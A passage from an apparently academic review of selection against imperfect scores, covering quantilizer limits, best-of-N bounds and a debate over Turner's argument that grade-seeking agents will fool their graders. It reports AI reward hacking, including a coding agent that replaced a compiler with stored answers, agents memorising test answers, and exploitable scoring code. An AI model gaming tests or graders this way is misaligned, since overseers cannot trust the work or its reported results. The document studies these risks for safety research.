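How well the guarantee protects against harm also depends on the base distribution. If one in ten of the staff's plans causes an accident, the guarantee allows a 10% quantilizer to cause one every time. Nearly all random sequences of actions would achieve nothing, and the few with high scores might mostly be exploits. Imitating human plans is safer but limits how far the quantilizer can improve on people. A language model is easy to sample from, but Khalifa and colleagues showed experimentally that a small amount of cheating in its training examples can greatly change how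 often it cheats later.

Repeated use is a particular problem for refinement loops because each round revises the last winner, so the limits multiply. After three rounds with a 10% quantilizer, a sequence of revisions can be up to 1,000 times as likely as it would be without selection, the same limit as for best-of-1,000. To stay within a factor of ten over ten rounds, a loop could favour a revision by a factor of only 1.26 in each round, which means picking at random from the top 79%. Risk also accumulates over separate uses, so a depot with a 1% daily risk of choosing an exploit has a 63% chance of choosing at least one in 100 days.

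More recent methods also limit how far selection can depart from the proposer's usual behaviour. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N can do as well as any method under strict conditions, but that it gets worse once N is too large. The paper's alternative penalises selecting a plan much more often than the proposer would produce it, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

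They also show that an inaccurate score limits every method. Let ε² be the average squared error of the score on ordinary plans. Let C measure how much a better planner would rely on plans that the proposer rarely writes. For a planner that chose evenly from the best 1% of proposals, C would be 100. In the worst case, any method of selection falls short of the better planner by at least

¼ √(C ε²)

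If the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 100, the shortfall is 0.125. The score has to be more accurate when good plans are rarer.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) comes closer to Taylor's idea. Its method penalises only the part of a plan's probability that exceeds M times its base probability. With M at 10, a 10% quantilizer would incur no penalty. Sriraman and Block prove that this method, too, doesn't get worse as N grows. But they find that plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if the score ranks most pairs correctly and the aim is to beat a typical answer as often as possible. This aim suits chatbot answers better than plans that risk rare disasters, because a disaster counts as just one loss.

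### Agents that want a high grade

Early stopping and quantilizers limit how far a planner pursues the score, but the score remains its aim. Turner argued in 2022 that this aim is itself the mistake. He considers a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them, in which all the actor wants is a high grade. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The actor wants a high output from the grader, whether or not the plan achieves what the grader is supposed to measure.
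2. Plans for acting in the real world are so numerous and varied that any grader people can build will badly overrate some of them.
3. Some of those overrated plans get higher grades than any plan that does what people want.
4. A capable enough actor can find them.
5. A capable enough actor will therefore choose a plan that fools the grader.

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. The argument applies even if the actor doesn't tamper with the grader's code or hardware. If the grader were a fixed mathematical function that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, an actor that wanted high predictions would still look for plans where the prediction is too high.

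Turner does not object to an agent using evaluations to pursue something other than a high evaluation. Suppose two planners at the depot use the same map program. One wants the parcels to arrive on time, and the other wants the program to predict that they will. They may produce identical rounds for months. Then both learn that the map shows a closed bridge as open. The first planner stops using the bridge, even though the program then predicts fewer on-time parcels. The second keeps the bridge in the round and starts looking for other closed roads that the map shows as open.

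Turner makes the same point with the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could raise him to care about working hard, or to care about her judgment of how hard he works. A son who cares about her judgment also works hard at first, but as he gets cleverer he finds easier ways to influence it. A son who cares about working hard can still misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans that he would misjudge.

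### Testing the premises

The first premise fits a hill-climbing loop as a whole, which behaves like the planner that seeks high predictions, but the proposer inside the loop may have other aims. Turner himself stresses that training an agent with grades doesn't necessarily make it want grades, and most of Khalifa's models didn't learn to tamper with the check from reward alone.

The second premise holds better for some tasks than for others. No search can get a plan that breaks the written rules past a sound checker such as VAL, but Turner's claim is about plans for the real world, where those rules can be wrong. The learned judges and simulators in earlier sections all had errors that a search could find.

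One critic replied that Turner's objection applies only to simple graders that nobody updates, that consider only a plan's predicted consequences, and that face an enormous range of possible plans. People could correct a grader as they discovered exploits, or have it mark down suspicious-looking plans. Turner doubts that a grader can keep up. He says that checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but not when the writer knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more selection, which supports the critic for moderate searches. Their experiments didn't include an actor that studied the grader and planned against it.

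The third premise can fail if scores have a maximum. If an honest round already gets 40 parcels out of 40, an exploit can't score higher. The actor would then have no reason to prefer the exploit, but no reason to avoid it either. Turner suspects that many bad plans would also get full marks. If so, the outcome depends on how many of the top-scoring plans are exploits, and therefore on how the proposer generates plans, as it does for a quantilizer.

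The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed because the searches differ so much in strength. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit an evaluator if its training directly rewards the evaluator's output, and that its success also depends on its ability and computing resources. Gui and colleagues found few failures in the 65 combinations they examined, but the answers were independent samples that no model had revised to raise the score. In SpecBench, by contrast, a coding agent could read the visible tests, and in one run it replaced a real compiler with a program that returned stored answers.

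The main dispute was about the alternative to plan-grading agents. A critic pointed out that people would still have to give an agent the right aims, which could go wrong in much the same way as building a grader. The mother who tries to teach her son to value hard work might instead teach him to value difficulty, so he takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse marks. A trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones might produce an agent that seeks pictures. An agent with slightly wrong aims would pursue them just as hard as Turner's actor pursues grades.

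Turner replied that aims don't have to be perfect. A person who cares about their children imperfectly still looks after them, while a grader that badly overrates a single plan can ruin everything if the actor finds that plan. The critic answered that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the actor can't find its errors. The critic also doubted that an agent with its own aims avoids the problem. In the critic's example, a diamond-making agent looking for cheaper methods will keep finding ones that add impurities, and its search will favour those whose impurities its idea of a diamond wrongly allows.

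Another participant defended Turner by separating how an agent thinks from how people get it to think that way. Training can go wrong in either design, but if it succeeds perfectly, the agent with its own aims does what people wanted, while the actor still looks for ways to fool the grader. The critic accepted that the designs differ but thought the size of each risk matters more than the number of risks. Graders also have an advantage when people don't yet know what they want, because graders can favour plans that help people find out. By the end, the two agreed that neither design was obviously better, though they still leaned towards different ones.

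The defender gives a good reason not to make high grades an agent's aim, but doesn't show that agents with aims of their own are safer in practice. That depends on how accurately people can instil those aims, and the participants had no measurements of this.

A refinement loop could provide some evidence if researchers planted a fault in the score, such as the closed bridge, and told the proposer both the score and the real aim. A proposer that cares about the parcels should report the fault when it notices it, while one that cares about the score should exploit it. Askarbekuly and colleagues came close to this test when they told coding agents about a hidden set of recordings, but they also made other changes, which may explain why the agents stopped memorising answers.

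The loop isn't safe just because the proposer reports every fault it detects. The proposer can write an exploit by accident, as AIRA2's agent apparently did with its faulty scoring code, and an acceptance rule that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will keep the exploit.
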